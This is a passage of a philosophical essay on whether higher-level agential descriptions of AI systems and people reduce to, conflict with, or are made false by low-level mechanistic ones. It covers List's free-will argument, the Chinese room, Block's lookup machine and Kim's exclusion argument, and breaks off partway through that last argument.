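The reverse doesn't hold, and List's proof relies on two assumptions. One is that there are infinitely many lower-level worlds, which is plausible if the laws of nature allow infinitely many starting conditions. The other is that the lower-level language is *countable*, meaning that we could number its sentences 1, 2, 3 and so on without leaving any out. English is countable because every English sentence is a finite string of letters, and we could list all such strings in order of length.

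There are then far more sets of worlds than sentences. Suppose that sentence 1 describes the set *S*₁, sentence 2 describes *S*₂, and so on. Given an endless series of different worlds *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃, ..., let *D* be the set that contains each *wₙ* exactly when *Sₙ* does not. *D* differs from each *Sₙ* over *wₙ*, so no sentence describes it. Georg Cantor used this method to show that some infinities are larger than others. It implies that only a vanishingly small fraction of the sets have a description.

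Supervenience guarantees that every higher-level sentence corresponds to a set of lower-level worlds, but not that any lower-level sentence describes that set. Since so few sets have a description, List thinks it would be a "cosmic coincidence" if every sentence of a science such as psychology corresponded to a set that can be described in the language of physics.

*Extending List's Levels* (Dewar, Fletcher and Hudetz, 2019) gives an example of a higher-level sentence that supervenes on the lower level but has no translation into it. The lower-level language has infinitely many basic sentences, which we can read as "lamp 0 is lit", "lamp 1 is lit" and so on, and it can combine them using "and", "or" and "not". The higher-level language has one basic sentence, *F*, which is true if all the lamps are lit and false otherwise. Any lower-level sentence is finite, so it leaves out some lamp. If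 the sentence is true when all the lamps are lit, switching off a lamp it doesn't mention leaves it true but makes *F* false.

The translation of *F* also depends on the choice of lower-level language. If we add the word "every" and a way of referring to lamps in general to that language, "every lamp is lit" translates *F* immediately.

List's proof establishes that supervenience doesn't guarantee a translation, but it doesn't justify his description of a translation as a coincidence. The higher-level language is countable too, so a reduction needs to match only the sets of physical worlds that its sentences pick out, not every set. People also don't choose their concepts by drawing such sets at random. To show that a translation is unlikely in a particular case, we would need to know how the higher-level concepts in that case relate to the lower-level vocabulary.

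### When dependence does bring translation

Dewar and colleagues identify two conditions that, together with supervenience, are enough for reducibility. The first, *compatibility*, requires a lower-level world and the higher-level world it determines to match on everything expressed in vocabulary the two languages share. In their setting, this also means that the lower-level worlds already contain the objects the higher level describes. A physics that mentioned only single particles would first need a way to refer to things made of particles.

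The other condition, *characterisability*, requires a joint theory, which is a set of sentences in the combined vocabulary of the two levels. These sentences must all be true together in every pair made up of a lower-level world and the higher-level world it determines, and in nothing else. Dewar and colleagues explain that for physics and psychology, this would be a theory that allows a distribution of physical and mental facts exactly when that distribution is possible.

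Suppose there is such a theory, and that its language has the standard logical resources, including "every" and "some". Because of supervenience, any two situations the theory allows will agree on the higher-level facts if they agree on all the lower-level ones, so the lower-level facts determine how each higher-level term applies. The logician Evert Beth proved that whenever a theory fixes a term indirectly in this way, it also implies an explicit definition of the term using only the remaining vocabulary. Replacing each higher-level term with its definition produces the translation.

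The lamps, in their original language, violate characterisability. A joint theory would have to exclude the situation in which every lamp is lit but *F* is false. But each sentence of the theory mentions only finitely many lamps, so any sentence that excludes this impossible situation also excludes a possible one, in which a lamp it doesn't mention is out and *F* is correctly false.

List accepts the result and considers compatibility a fairly mild requirement, but he objects to characterisability. He thinks it comes close to assuming *bridge laws*, which are explicit rules linking the terms of one level to those of another. He points out that we often can't state such laws, and he doubts that physics and psychology have a joint description. Dewar and colleagues agree that characterisability is a strong condition, but deny that it amounts to assuming reducibility, since the joint theory need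 not consist of a physical theory and a psychological theory with bridge laws added. Their result also requires only that a joint theory exist, not that anyone can write it down. Our failure to state bridge laws is therefore weak evidence against reducibility in principle, though it is good evidence that we don't have a reduction now.

List's map assigns a higher-level world to every lower-level one. Dewar and colleagues also suggest letting the map leave out some lower-level worlds, because a quantum vacuum may determine no chemical facts beyond trivial ones, and the chemistry of Venus's atmosphere may determine no biological facts. Similarly, many arrangements of circuits may determine no facts about beliefs and goals.

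### The proof applied to a digital computer

List's proof needs infinitely many lower-level worlds, but an idealised digital computer has only finitely many states. The following check on the proof is not part of List's argument or of Dewar and colleagues' reply.

A machine with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ states. A higher-level state that supervenes on these corresponds to some set of them. An engineer can describe any such set by listing its members: "the memory contains 0000000011, or 0000000101, or …". The list may be long, but it is finite, so every such higher-level state has a finite lower-level description and the proof doesn't apply.

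The remaining problem is the length of the description. A machine with 10 bits has 1,024 states, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ sets of these states. An engineer can describe any set with a table of 1,024 bits, writing a 1 for each state in the set and a 0 for each state outside it. For most sets, no other code can be much shorter. There are only 2¹⁰¹⁴ − 1 strings shorter than 1,014 bits, so fewer than one set in 1,024 can have a description that short. The table doubles in length with each bit of memory added, and for a machine with 300 bits it would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

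This calculation has the same weakness as the talk of coincidence, because the sets that people have words for aren't typical. "Most of the ten bits are 1" picks out 386 states in a few words. The robot's programmers chose where to store the record about Bridge Street, so they can describe "the record reads closed" just as briefly. The calculation shows only that a short description isn't guaranteed, so someone who claims a higher-level state has one needs to produce it.

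The finite case also covers only the internal states of one kind of machine. Beliefs can occur in other kinds of system and may depend on the system's surroundings, so for belief in general the set of lower-level possibilities may well be infinite. But a defender of an agential description of one digital computer can't use List's proof to show that translating the description is impossible. They need to argue that the translation would be too long to use or would leave something out.

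List anticipates this kind of argument. Even where a translation exists, he says, it may be so long that the higher-level description remains irreducible in practice. He cites a 1974 argument by Jerry Fodor about money. Some physical description may cover every monetary exchange so far, whether people used coins, notes or bank transfers. But Fodor thought that we would have to check the cases one by one to be convinced of this, and that the description would almost certainly not match any kind of thing in the laws of physics.

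### A machine with four states

A higher level can also have laws of its own, whether or not anyone can translate its terms. For example, a machine that goes through four states in a fixed cycle, 1→2→3→4→1, is deterministic at the lower level because each state has exactly one successor. The table compares two ways of grouping its states in pairs.

| Grouping | What an observer of the groups sees, starting from state 1 | Does the current group fix the next one? |
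|---|---|---|
| A = {1, 2}, B = {3, 4} | A, A, B, B, A, A, … | No. State 1 leads to A again, but state 2 leads to B. |
| C = {1, 3}, D = {2, 4} | C, D, C, D, C, D, … | Yes. C always leads to D, and D to C. |

Both groupings supervene on the same four states and are equally coarse, but only the C/D level has an exact law for which group comes next. Its groups alternate, and someone could discover and use that law without knowing about states 1 to 4. At the A/B level, if all four states are equally likely at the start, group A is followed by A half the time and by B half the time.

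Mathematicians call a grouping like C/D *lumpable*. If *T* is the machine's own rule and *s* assigns each state to its group, there is a higher-level rule *T*′ such that

*s*(*T*(*x*)) = *T*′(*s*(*x*)) for every state *x*.

Running the machine for one step and then grouping must give the same answer as grouping first and then applying the higher-level rule. For example, the machine moves from state 3 to state 4, which is in D. Grouping first puts state 3 in C, and the higher-level rule also takes C to D. For a machine that moves at random, the condition is that all the states in a group have the same probability of moving into any given other group.

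Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) use this idea in *Software in the natural world* to explain what makes something software. When a computer carries out the command `c=a+b`, the new value of `c` depends on the values of `a` and `b` but not on the details of the transistors that store them. They call a higher level *causally closed* if setting its variables is enough to guarantee particular outcomes for other variables at the same level. The C/D level is causally closed in this sense. An engineer who puts the machine into C, by whichever of the two states is easier, can be sure that D will follow. If she puts it into A without choosing between states 1 and 2, she can't be sure what will follow.

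This independence depends on the robot's memory being designed to correct small differences before they affect the program. As long as the cells work, the program treats 111 and 110 in the same way, because both read "closed". If one more cell loses its charge, 111 becomes 110 and still reads "closed", but 110 may become 100, which reads "open". The difference between the two original patterns then changes the program's next step. Engineers can prevent this by having the program restore all three cells to the majority value after each reading, so that the program's laws continue to hold.

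Rosas and colleagues suggest that living things may have similar levels without a designer. It is almost impossible to control the momentum of one molecule in a glass of water but easy to warm the whole glass. An organism that has to control itself and its surroundings without using too much energy would therefore benefit from levels at which coarse interventions have reliable effects.

They acknowledge that causal closure is necessary for software-like processes, and also treat it as sufficient to explore the consequences. This would be too broad as a definition of software. If we put all four states of the machine into a single group, the result has an exact law, "the machine stays in the group", but describes no interesting program. An exact law also doesn't make a level agential, since the alternation between C and D follows one but involves no goals.

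The A/B level can also be predicted from its own history. An observer who has just seen B followed by A knows that the machine is in state 1 and will stay in A for another step. If she has seen A twice in a row, she knows that B is next. After one step, the history of the groups predicts the next group as well as the exact state does. For this reason, Rosas and colleagues use a system's whole history, not only its current state. Their method sorts histories by the futures they predict, then compares predictions made from the higher level's past with those made from the lower level's past.

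In other systems, the higher-level history doesn't help predict what happens next. List's example is a repeatedly tossed coin. A detailed description of each toss may determine how the coin lands, but at the level of "heads" and "tails" the earlier results give no indication of the next one.

### Several options and deterministic circuits

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2011) applies the same idea to choice. He responds to a standard argument that no action is free in a deterministic world, because a free action requires that the agent could have done something else and determinism allows only one possible future. Philosophers who think free will and determinism are compatible have often replied by weakening the meaning of "could". On one such view, the committee member could have voted "no" if she would have succeeded had she tried. List objects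 that someone too deeply obsessed ever to try anything else would pass this test. He keeps the stronger requirement that more than one course of action really is possible for the agent.

List argues that "possible" means different things at different levels. An action is physically possible if it is consistent with the laws of physics and the complete physical state of the world. It is *agentially* possible if it is consistent with the state of the agent and her surroundings as described at the level of agency. The agential state is less detailed, so it can allow more than one future. At the A/B level, the machine in group A can either stay in A or move to B, although each of its lower-level states has only one successor. Similarly, two different states of the committee member's brain might correspond to the same beliefs, goals and circumstances, with one leading to a raised arm and the other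 not. Both votes would then be agentially possible. He makes the same argument about AI systems that run on deterministic logic gates.

Physics may contain an example too. In *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014), the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield discusses the pilot-wave theory, a version of quantum mechanics in which particles always have exact positions and everything evolves deterministically. If we describe only the quantum state and leave out the particles' positions, the evolution is indeterministic. When the wave splits into separate packets, the description continues with just one of them, and the omitted positions determine which. Butterfield recommends List's account to those who think that free will involves this kind of higher-level indeterminism. List adds that a higher level can also be deterministic when a lower one is random.

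Coarse-graining can leave an agent with more than one option, but it doesn't always do so. If beliefs, goals and circumstances were grouped like C and D, each agential state would have only one successor, and the agent would have no alternatives at any level. Whether human psychology resembles A/B or C/D is an empirical question, and List accepts that some scientific discoveries would force us to give up his view.

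This creates a tension between an agent having options and the agential level having its own laws. Suppose the lower level, including the agent's surroundings, is deterministic. If the agential level is lumpable, the current agential state fixes the next one, so only one option is open. If two options are open, two lower-level states that count as the same agential state lead to different actions, and something below the level of agency determines which action the agent takes. An agent with open options running on deterministic circuits therefore can't be as independent of those circuits as `c=a+b` is. Whether the agent's reasons still control what she does is a question about causes.

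List's claim that a free choice can be predictable is hard to fit into this model. He always orders a non-alcoholic drink in restaurants, and his friends can predict it, but he insists that he could order something else. By the definition above, this requires at least one possible history in which he has the same agential state and orders wine. If his preferences are part of that state and always settle the order, no such history exists. He could reply that his preferences make wine very unlikely without excluding it. But he also argues for open options without relying on coarse-graining. To explain someone's behaviour by her goals, he says, we assume that she had several options, evaluated them and chose one. On this argument, the options come from the way we explain actions, and the four-state machine shows only that deterministic circuits need not rule them out.

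### Whether the openness is only ignorance

One objection is that nothing about the four-state machine is really open. When it is in group A, it is always in either state 1 or state 2. If it is in state 1, it can't move to B on the next step, and an observer who thinks it might doesn't know which state it is in. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes List's account as tying agency to unpredictability at the higher level, and objects to compatibilist views of this kind on the grounds that "subjective ignorance can only provide the illusion of free will".

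List would reject the description, since he denies that free will requires unpredictability. His fuller reply is that the objection mixes levels. To say what an agent "can" do is to use the language of agency, which List argues cannot refer to the exact physical state of the agent's brain. The language of physics can refer to that state but has no terms for actions or choices. So he thinks it makes little sense to say that, given her exact physical state, it was agentially impossible for the committee member to vote "no". He also holds that the world is deterministic or indeterministic only relative to a level. In his view, agential possibility is as scientifically respectable as the beliefs and desires we already use to explain behaviour.

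The claim about mixing levels is hard to defend for the four-state machine. "The machine is in state 1, so its next group will be A" combines the two levels, and it is both meaningful and true. List's own framework lets us say it, because the map *s* connects every lower-level state to a higher-level one. He supports his reply by saying that there is arguably no relation of reducibility between the physical and agential levels. But in a digital computer with finitely many states, any higher-level state that supervenes on the machine's state has a lower-level description, even if it is far too long to write out. Combining the levels may be impractical for such a machine, but it isn't a mistake about language.

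Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, objects more directly. List had said that one could refute his account by showing that determinism at the physical level rules out doing otherwise at the agential level. Gebharter constructs a simple probabilistic model meant to show this, and argues that it relies only on assumptions List is already committed to.

A defender of List could concede that statements combining the levels make sense, but deny that they answer the question people ask about agents. When the secretary wonders whether the committee member could have voted "no", she wants to know whether the member's beliefs, goals and circumstances left that open, not whether a complete description of every neuron did. The disagreement is about which facts to hold fixed when we say what an agent can do. Only one future is possible if we hold all the physical facts fixed,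 but several may be possible if we hold only the agential facts fixed. List chooses the agential facts because our best explanations of human behaviour use them, so his case for open options is only as strong as the case for those explanations.

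## Whether a low-level description can make an agential one false

List's case for open options rests on explanations that cite beliefs and goals. A critic can object that such explanations are simply false of machines, because engineers know what happens inside a computer and have found only mechanism. List imagines a critic who accepts that it is useful to talk as if AI systems were agents, but insists that their algorithms "leave no room for real intentional agency". His reply is short. With the steps he leaves implicit filled in, it goes roughly like this:

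1. Descriptions at different levels use different concepts, and so draw different distinctions.
2. Two descriptions conflict only if they cannot both be true.
3. A description of a system's logic gates or stored numbers neither includes nor entails the claim that the system has no goals.
4. A neural description of a person does not refute a description of her reasons.
5. So the existence of an algorithmic description of a system does not refute a description of it as an agent.

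### Testing the steps

Two descriptions can be incompatible even if they use different concepts. "The three memory cells hold 100" and "the record reads closed" belong to different levels, but they can't both be true of the delivery robot's memory, because the majority rule makes 100 count as "open".

Supervenience makes conflicts of this kind possible for beliefs and goals too. If a thing's goals depend on the physical facts about it and its surroundings, a complete description of those facts determines which goals it has, if any. A complete physical description of a brick rules out its wanting to reach Mill Lane, even though the word "want" never appears in the description. So the claim about gates and stored numbers is too strong as a general rule, because some low-level descriptions do entail that a system has no goals.

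The conclusion still holds because the critic usually relies on the much weaker claim that a complete account of the robot in terms of gates exists, rather than on a particular fact about those gates. Some complete physical account would exist whether or not the robot had goals. Similarly, in the toy memory, some pattern of charges underlies the record whether it reads "open" or "closed". Knowing only that there is a pattern therefore doesn't reveal what the record reads, although knowing that the pattern is 100 would show that it reads "open".

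The critic who infers that a system has no goals because it has a low-level description needs a rule such as "anything with a complete low-level description has no goals". The committee member is a counterexample. People have goals, even though Dennett, in a passage that List quotes, describes a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism, with no extra ingredient.

The critic might stress the word "only" and say that the robot is circuits and nothing else. This rules out a ghost in addition to the circuits, but not the things that circuits form when engineers connect them in a certain way, such as the registers in Jonas and Kording's simulated processor.

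Descriptions can also compete without contradicting each other. If the logic gates fully explain why a robot turned left, its belief may seem to play no part in causing the turn. Learning the mechanism might also remove someone's reason for ascribing a belief to the robot without showing that the ascription is false.

List's argument shows that an agential description can be consistent with a low-level one, but it provides no evidence that any particular system has beliefs or goals. The same five steps would defend the claim that an adding machine wants to finish its sum, because the existence of a circuit diagram doesn't refute that claim either.

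### Searle on borrowed goals

The comparison with people assumes that a program relates to a robot's goals much as neurons relate to a person's. Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, gives a reason to doubt this. He imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. The people outside call the symbols they send in "questions" and the ones he hands back "answers". His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

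In Searle's thought experiment, he does everything a computer does when it runs a program. He concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, or for *intentionality*, the property that beliefs and goals have of being about something.

Searle applies the same reasoning to robots. Suppose that, without his knowing it, some of the symbols he receives come from a television camera and some of those he hands out operate a robot's motors. In his view, the robot has no beliefs or goals, and moves as it does because of its wiring and its program. We speak as if it had them because our tools are extensions of our purposes. People say that an automatic door "knows when to open" because of its photoelectric cell, but the only real purposes belong to the people who make and use the door. On this view, the goal of getting a parcel to 14 Mill Lane belongs to the delivery company,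 and we attribute it to the robot because the robot is the company's tool.

Searle nevertheless accepts, as List argues, that a low-level description and an agential one can both be true of the same system. He asks whether a digital computer could think, if "digital computer" means anything that we can correctly describe, at some level, as running a program. He answers "of course, yes", because people fit that description and people think. But he argues that people think because their brains have certain causal powers, not because they run a program. He leaves open whether other materials could have the same powers, and compares this with asking whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll.

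But Searle's argument limits what List can conclude from the human case. The committee member has goals even though she has a complete mechanism, so having a complete mechanism doesn't rule out having goals. Searle could still hold that a system lacks goals if its behaviour results from a program alone, because he denies that her behaviour does. List therefore needs a separate reply to the Chinese room.

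List's account of free will suggests a reply. He says that free will would belong to an AI system as a whole and not to the computer running it, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain. Similarly, the man in the room may be only one part of a system that understands Chinese. His failure to understand it would not show that the system doesn't, just as a single neuron's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that a person can't. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His opponents can say that the man now contains two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle finds this absurd, since the supposed Chinese system knows only that one squiggle follows another.

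The Chinese room thought experiment doesn't show which side is right, because both sides would expect the man to say in English that he understands no Chinese.

Dennett argued in 1987 that borrowed goals are not different in kind from ours. On his account, natural selection in effect designed people as machines for preserving their genes. If a robot's goals are borrowed because a designer gave it them for the designer's own purposes, then human goals are borrowed too. Searle could answer that, wherever the robot's goals come from, nothing in it is about Mill Lane unless someone interprets it that way. Dennett's argument therefore works against anyone who thinks that a designed thing can't have goals of its own, but it doesn't refute Searle's claim about programs.

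Searle also says that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational and even irresistible to ascribe beliefs to it, as long as we knew nothing more about it. We would stop once we could explain its behaviour in another way, especially if we knew that it had a program. Someone who discovered that a man inside was shuffling symbols by rule would regard the robot as an "ingenious mechanical dummy". If Searle is right, a low-level account can remove the grounds for an agential description without contradicting it.

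This standard is hard to apply evenly. Suppose neuroscientists could predict from the committee member's neurons alone that she would raise her arm. They could then account for her behaviour without mentioning an intention, but few people would conclude that she hadn't intended to vote. Searle could reply that we have other grounds for ascribing an intention to her. He thinks we ascribe mental states to dogs partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. His argument would then rest mostly on the similarity of material, and he doesn't provide a test for which materials have the right causal powers.

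### Churchland on whether people have beliefs

In 1981 Paul Churchland argued that everyday talk of beliefs and desires amounts to a theory of how people work, that this theory is radically false, and that a completed neuroscience will replace it. This view is called *eliminative materialism*. Churchland said the theory explained almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, learning or how someone catches a ball on the run, had made no real progress since the ancient Greeks, and fitted badly with what scientists were learning about the brain.

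Phlogiston is the standard comparison. Chemists once explained burning as the escape of this substance from the burning material. Later chemists concluded that phlogiston didn't exist, rather than discovering what it was made of. If beliefs turn out to be like phlogiston, then the committee member never had the reasons that were supposed to explain her vote, and List's example fails.

Eliminative materialism doesn't support concluding that a system has no goals merely because its behavior has a mechanistic explanation. Chemists gave up phlogiston because of what they learned about burning, including the fact that metals get heavier when heated in air, and not merely because burning has a chemical description. Churchland likewise bases his case on a mismatch he expects between beliefs and the workings of the brain. If he is right about people, however, examining the inside of a machine could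 show in the same way that it has no beliefs.

A common objection to eliminative materialism is that it refutes itself, because anyone who asserts that there are no beliefs must believe it. Churchland replied with a parallel from biology. Some people once thought that living things must have a special ingredient called vital spirit. A defender of this view could say that anyone who denies vital spirit must be wrong, since without it he would be dead and unable to deny anything. This argument assumes the theory in dispute, and so does the objection about belief.

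A better reason for keeping beliefs is how much we would lose without them. List points out that economics, political science, anthropology and history all explain what people do by treating them as agents who make choices. Without that assumption, we would have to think of people as organisms moved around by outside factors, like air molecules in a thermodynamic system. Churchland could reply that he is predicting what a future science will do, not recommending that historians stop mentioning motives now. But we have some reason to trust a theory that works so widely, and nobody has produced the replacement. Until someone does, List can reasonably use people as his example.

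### Useful but untrue

List's critic can accept everything so far and still say that talk of a robot's goals is useful but untrue. If his reason is that the robot is really a mechanism, the consistency argument answers that objection. But he may simply doubt that useful descriptions have to be true.

List replies that explanatory success is evidence of agency, just as the success of physics is evidence that gravity exists. He doesn't think that being an agent is the same as being usefully describable as one. He compares the usefulness of the description to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not the ability itself.

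The success of an agential description is good evidence that the description is true until we find something inside the system that explains the success differently. Similarly, a driving licence is good evidence that its holder can drive until we learn that she has lost her sight.

### What the low-level account contains

Suppose that engineers open up three delivery robots, all of which turned left at the barrier on Bridge Street. The first contains the map and the route search. The second has no map and turns left at every obstacle, which happened to take it into Station Road. The third contains a radio link to a driver in an office. The robots can be distinguished by the contents of their low-level accounts, but not by the existence of a complete account, since all three have one. The second robot didn't believe that Station Road leads to Mill Lane. In the third case, the driver believed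 it, not the robot.

A famous eighteenth-century chess-playing machine was a fraud of this last kind. Wolfgang von Kempelen first exhibited it in 1770 as a mechanical figure seated at a cabinet, and over several decades audiences in Europe and America watched it beat most of its opponents. A skilled player hidden in the cabinet controlled the arm. Spectators who expected the figure to protect its queen were predicting its moves sensibly, and they were right that a player's goals explained the moves, but they wrongly attributed those goals to the figure.

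Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes an unintelligent machine that can hold a conversation. Its programmers list every string of sentences that people could type one after another within an hour, then keep only those that read as conversations in which at least one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence A, the machine picks at random a string that begins with A and types its second sentence, B. If the person then types C, the machine picks a string that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. To make the answers convincing, the programmers might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

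This machine gives a sensible reply to anything anyone types during the hour. Block thinks it nevertheless "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it on the list.

Such a machine would be impossibly large. Block considers an estimate on which there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. The number of strings would be

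(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. This is a fair reply for a definition. For evidence about actual machines, though, the size matters a great deal. No real system could hold the full table, so someone who has a long and varied conversation with one has good reason to think that it isn't simply looking up whole conversations. Block suggests that a smaller table combined with some tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and lose the thread.

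Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its processing is too elementary. Intelligence, in his view, needs some "richness" of processing, though he admits that he can't say much about what this is. It needn't resemble ours. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films but whose psychology works on different principles, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He doesn't object that people made the machine. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents produced it. He also doesn't think the problem is simply that the machine's replies are copies, because an identical machine that came about by a cosmic accident would be no more intelligent.

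An internal account can also show that one ascription is false without refuting others. Block describes a man called Jones who plays brilliantly against two chess grandmasters at once by playing Black in one game and White in the other, and copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. Anyone who thought Jones had planned a fine attack was mistaken, but he still has plenty of beliefs and goals, including the goal of looking like a genius.

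### What a belief requires inside

Whether a finding about a system's internal workings can refute the claim that it has a belief depends on what having a belief requires. Some philosophers think it requires almost nothing in particular of those workings. Block quotes Michael Dummett's view that a robot that behaved in the essential ways like a speaker of a language would have as good a claim as a person to know what its words mean, "even though their internal mechanisms were entirely different".

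According to Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Dennett held a similar view. He imagined a person, Mary, and two robots built to act like her. Ruth's internal processes follow Mary's as closely as you like, while Sally gets the same results by a different method, so her delays and slips may not match Mary's. Ascribing Mary's beliefs to either robot predicts its actions equally well. For Dennett, this is enough to justify the ascription, which involves no commitment about how Mary or the robots work inside. Stich explains that this position is attractive because it lets people go on regarding themselves as believers and responsible agents whatever brain scientists discover.

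Dennett allowed exceptions to this view. In response to Block, he suggested that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the computing resources needed. Block points out that this is already a condition on the system's internal processing. He also thinks it is a bad condition, because some version of his lookup machine may meet it if postponing the explosion for long enough is sufficient, and people may fail it if the system has to avoid the explosion altogether.

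Dennett conceded to Stich that some imaginable discoveries would overturn our views about who has beliefs, such as finding that certain "people" were organic puppets remotely controlled by Martians. Stich replies that the puppets would be just as predictable after the discovery as before. If the discovery ought to change our minds, having beliefs must involve more than being predictable as a believer.

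Stich takes a belief to be an internal state that is identified by its role and can help cause behaviour. On his view, when we say that someone believes a street is closed, we mean that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say sincerely that the street is closed. The similarity depends partly on what she would infer from her state. People who make familiar mistakes in reasoning can still have beliefs, since we make the same mistakes, but it is hard to say what someone believes if her inferences are nothing like ours. Stich accepts that, on this view, there are no beliefs if the brain turns out not to have the kind of organisation that everyday psychology assumes.

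By his standard, the delivery robot's engineers could check the explanation that it turned left because it believed Bridge Street was closed. If they found that the route search never reads the record of closed streets, and that a fault in the right wheel caused the turn, the explanation would be false, even if the robot had made the same turn at the same minute and arrived at Mill Lane on time.

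## What low-level explanations leave out, and whether beliefs and goals are causes

Suppose the delivery robot's engineers find that its route search did read the record of closed streets, so the explanation that cites its belief passes Stich's test. A critic could still say that voltages turned the wheels, so nobody needs to mention the belief. The critic might mean that the voltages explain the robot's behavior better, or that the belief doesn't cause anything. The second claim is much stronger, and the arguments for and against it are different.

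### A peg that doesn't fit

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a board with a round hole and a square hole, and a cubical peg that goes through only the square one. In *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, Sober (1999) describes a round hole 1 inch across, a square hole 1 inch on each side, and a peg 15/16 of an inch on each side. The peg's face measures 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches, from corner to corner, so it can't go through the round hole. The same explanation works for oak, steel or glass, as long as the peg and board are rigid.

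In principle, a physicist could instead list every particle in the peg and the board and calculate what happens when someone pushes the peg. Putnam thought this would be either no explanation or a "terrible" one. It includes a lot of detail that doesn't affect the result, and it covers only one peg and one board. A steel peg of the same size would need a new calculation, and someone who read both might not notice that the two pegs fail to fit for the same reason. Putnam held that the more general explanation is objectively better, because science looks for laws.

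Sober replies that an explanation can include too much detail and still explain. It is a mistake to say that the peg doesn't fit because it is green, since the colour has no effect on where the peg goes. The particles do have an effect, so describing them does explain why the peg doesn't fit. Someone who wants a short answer may find that explanation tedious, but this reflects the person's interests rather than a flaw in the explanation.

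He also thinks that detail can be worth having. Suppose that every cigarette contains one of two carcinogens, that the first gives a smoker a 20% chance of lung cancer and the second a 10% chance, and that half of smokers inhale each. (The numbers are invented, but the structure is Sober's.) The general explanation, that a patient smoked, gives her cancer a probability of

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%.

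A doctor who knows which carcinogen the patient inhaled can replace this average with the figure for that carcinogen. If the two carcinogens tend to cause different tumours that respond to different drugs, the doctor can also treat her better. Yet Putnam's view implies that the explanation that names the carcinogen is worse than the one that leaves it out.

Sober concludes that generality and depth are both virtues of an explanation, and that no objective rule ranks one above the other. By "depth" he means physical detail. Other philosophers use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for explanations that would still hold if many details changed. Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, include this second kind of depth among the advantages that philosophers claim for higher-level explanations, along with abstractness and easier computation.

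Higher-level explanations aren't always more general than lower-level ones. *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back* compares two explanations of computer errors. The first, a glitch in a program, applies to every computer that runs the program, whatever its hardware, while the second, vibration, applies to every computer with the same hardware, whatever program it runs. Each covers cases that the other misses, so which is more general depends on which cases need explaining.

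Putnam's example therefore shows that a particle-by-particle account can leave out what many cases have in common, which is worth knowing. It doesn't show that such an account fails to explain a single case. Even this weaker result is a problem for a critic who objects to saying that the robot has a belief. If he wants to know why robots from four manufacturers all took Station Road that morning, he won't learn from their circuit diagrams that the robots all had the same information about Bridge Street.

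### Laws that physics states only as a list

Putnam's peg example concerns a single event. Fodor (1974) extended the argument to the laws of whole sciences. He opposed the common inference that psychological theories must reduce to physical theories because everything psychology studies is also part of what physics studies.

One of Fodor's examples is Gresham's law in economics, which holds that bad money drives out good. Monetary exchanges have little in common physically. Elffers (2019), in *Linguistics as a “special science”*, quotes his examples of "strings of wampum" and signed cheques.

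Suppose that a higher-level law says that P brings about Q. P can take the physical forms A₁, A₂ and so on, and Q can take the forms B₁, B₂ and so on. Physics supplies a separate law for each pair:

- A₁ brings about B₁, A₂ brings about B₂, and so on.
- So "A₁ or A₂ or …" brings about "B₁ or B₂ or …".
- P occurs exactly when A₁ or A₂ or … occurs, and Q exactly when B₁ or B₂ or … occurs.
- So P brings about Q.

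Fodor thought the second line is true but isn't a law, because a string of unlike things joined by "or" doesn't name a kind of thing that physical laws are about. The third line has the same defect. In his view, a derivation that relies on such lines doesn't explain why "P brings about Q" is a law.

Sober isn't persuaded. He says his own sense of mystery subsides when he looks at the derivation, and he points out that some respectable laws look like lists. For example, water at a certain pressure boils if its surroundings are hotter than 100°C, which means at 101°C, or at 102°C, and so on. A defender of Fodor can answer that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, but coins and cheques work by different processes. Sober accepts the difference but doesn't see why it should stop a list from being a law. Other critics doubt that the cases are so different. According to the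 Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability*, an early objection was that if all examples of memory are similar, they may share a physical property.

Heating controllers with quite different circuits all turn the boiler off at the temperature the householder chose. An engineer can derive this from physics for each model, and each derivation is a good explanation of that model. But the derivations together don't explain why so many different circuits follow the same rule. The circuits follow it because manufacturers wanted controllers that did and rejected designs that didn't. This is an explanation in terms of purposes and selection, and stating it in physical terms would require describing the manufacturers physically too.

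### The exclusion argument

Sober and Putnam disagree about which explanation is better, but both allow that the higher-level one cites something real. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim raised a more serious problem, known as the *exclusion argument*. His examples were about people, but the argument applies in the same way to the robot's belief that Bridge Street is closed:

1. The belief is not identical to the robot's physical state, because different physical states could produce the same belief.
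2. The belief supervenes on that physical state.
3. The turn of the wheels is a physical event, so some physical state was sufficient to cause it, and this is the state on which the belief supervenes.
4. If a physical state is causally sufficient for an effect, nothing else that supervenes on that state causes the effect.
5. So the belief did not cause the turn.

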